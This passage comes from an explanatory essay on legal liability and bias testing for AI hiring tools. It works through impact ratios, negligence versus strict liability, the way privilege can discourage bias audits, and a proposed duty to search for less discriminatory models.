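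But a vendor doesn't control how employers use its scores. Suppose a tool rates 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B as "strong", and another 30 from each group as "good". An employer that interviews only the strong applicants has an impact ratio of 0.67. An employer that also interviews the good ones selects 60 people from group A and 50 from group B, a ratio of 0.83. The same tool fails the four-fifths rule at the first employer and passes it at the second. If the vendor were solely responsible, employers would have no reason to choose their cut-offs carefully.

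The dispute over applicant data in the Workday case shows the danger of an employer and a vendor sharing responsibility without agreeing on who does the work. A contract could settle in advance who produces the evidence by requiring the employer to supply data on which groups applicants belong to, the vendor to calculate the results for each position, and both to keep those results.

Outsiders still have a role because insiders work from a list of problems written inside the company. Entrants in Twitter's bounty raised harms that its staff had not tested for. But outsiders need access to the system and some protection from lawsuits, and they cannot fix it themselves.

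### Negligence and strict liability

Liability rules can also influence how hard companies search for failures. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was.

A classic formula for negligence, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, treats an omission as careless if

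cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a search for unknown failures would cost a vendor $40,000. There is a 10% chance that its tool has a failure that would do $1 million of harm, and the search would certainly find it in time for a free repair. The expected harm is $100,000, so the search is worth doing. Whether the vendor does it depends on what it expects to pay:

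| Legal rule | Expected cost without a search | Cost with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts call the failure unforeseeable | $0 | $40,000 |
| Negligence, if courts call the missing search careless | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability, if victims always recover | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability, if victims recover one time in five | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Negligence law gives the vendor no reason to search if courts excuse any failure that the industry had not thought of. That rule could even penalize vendors for searching, because a company that finds a hint of a problem can no longer call it unforeseeable. A court could avoid this by asking whether a reasonable search would have found the failure, as in the second row. But judges would then have to decide in hindsight which searches would have been reasonable for a problem nobody had described.

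Under strict liability, they don't have to answer that question. Strict liability gives a vendor reason to look for failures that no regulator or judge has imagined, since the vendor pays for them either way. The last row shows its weakness. In this example, the search pays for itself only if victims recover damages at least 40% of the time, and rejected applicants seldom know that a tool screened them. Strict liability therefore works only with disclosure and access to data.

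It also has a drawback that the table leaves out. A company would pay for failures that even an excellent search could not have found, and small vendors might leave the market or stop selling useful tools. Applicants would not always benefit from that, because employers may return to a human process that is also biased, as Amsterdam did.

Disparate-impact law falls between the two rules. An employer can be liable even if it neither intended to discriminate nor was careless, but it can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it. The Justice Department's reading would move the law much closer to liability for fault. Colorado's repealed duty of reasonable care was a negligence rule. The EU's duty to manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks raises the same difficulty about failures nobody has imagined.

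### The incentive not to measure

All of these rules can discourage testing if the results help the other side in court. An employer that calculates an impact ratio of 0.6 has produced the evidence for the first step of a claim against itself. If it had never asked applicants for their race, it would have had no such evidence to hand over. Missing data can help a defendant, whatever the reason they are missing. Workday, for example, argued that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data did not record it.

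The Justice Department's opinion also raises the worry that an employer that measures disparities and acts on them might face a claim from the group that previously did better. The opinion can complicate decisions about whether to keep testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

Attorney-client privilege offers companies one way to look for failures without giving their opponents evidence, which is better than not looking. Houston Harbaugh calls Beeler's ruling a "roadmap" and advises companies to have lawyers choose the data and methods for the tests, record that the purpose is legal advice, and keep these tests separate from any done for a regulator.

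The privilege also means that other people learn little from the tests. Workday limited access to them to those who needed them to give legal advice. The lawyers can recommend a repair, but engineers who never see the results may find it harder to recognise the same failure in the next product. Beeler held that mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege, so Workday could say that it tests for bias without revealing what it found. A buyer who reads that a vendor tests for bias should therefore ask for the results.

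A more demanding approach is to protect companies that test their systems and correct the problems they find. US credit law has a narrow rule of this kind. A lender can keep the results of a voluntary self-test confidential if it takes appropriate corrective action. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, so it excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, the method most likely to reveal a disparity in an AI system.

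A similar rule for hiring could cover that analysis if the company fixed the problem and reported it to a regulator. The rule should not prevent people already harmed from claiming compensation, or a company could discriminate for years and then gain immunity by testing late.

### A duty to search for alternatives

Emily Black, who co-wrote the paper on D-hacking, and other colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models in employment, housing and credit. Their case rests on model multiplicity, a finding from computer science that developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but make different decisions about individuals. Those models can also differ in their effects on groups.

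Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and half of each group can do the job:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Correct decisions | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 45 able, 15 not | 35 able, 5 not | 160 of 200 | 0.67 |
| Model 2 | 40 able, 10 not | 40 able, 10 not | 160 of 200 | 1.00 |

Either model gives the employer 100 people, 80 of whom can do the job. A developer that compares only accuracy might release the first without learning that the second was possible. Black and her co-authors argue that an employer can hardly call the first model necessary when an equally accurate one was possible. They therefore want companies to show, in their defence at the second step of a claim, that they made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. The Justice Department would leave the whole search to the person suing, who has neither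 the model nor the data.

The proposal would give the work to whoever can do it most easily. Companies would also benefit less from ignorance, because a company that had not looked would have a weaker defence. In practice, though, employers can't be sure that two models are equally accurate, because of selective labels. Comparing hundreds of models also risks D-hacking, unless the developer checks the chosen model on new data.

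The constitutional objection is harder to answer. A developer that chooses the second model because of its impact ratio has taken race into account, and ten fewer people from group A get an interview. The Office of Legal Counsel regards adopting even a neutral practice to change the racial balance as intentional discrimination against the group that loses.

Supporters can reply that timing matters, because the New Haven firefighters had already taken the exam when the city threw out their results. In the same case, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A developer that chooses between models before release doesn't take away a result anyone has already earned, and the model doesn't need anyone's race as an input. The third step of a disparate-impact claim, which the office would keep,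 also requires somebody to compare the racial effects of two practices.

These replies are strongest when the alternative corrects a mistake, as the new label for the health-risk score did. They are weaker when a developer keeps adjusting a model until it reaches a chosen ratio, as pymetrics's software did with 0.8. The Supreme Court has not decided how far disparate-impact law can go before it conflicts with equal protection, so a duty to search is legally safer if it requires looking for equally good alternatives and sets no target.

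The objection also applies less to measuring than to what a company does with the result. The Office of Legal Counsel insists that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally. An employer that stopped comparing results by race, for fear of being accused of favouritism, would not discover that its software favoured one group. Language models favoured Black candidates when Karvonen and Marks tested them with realistic hiring prompts.
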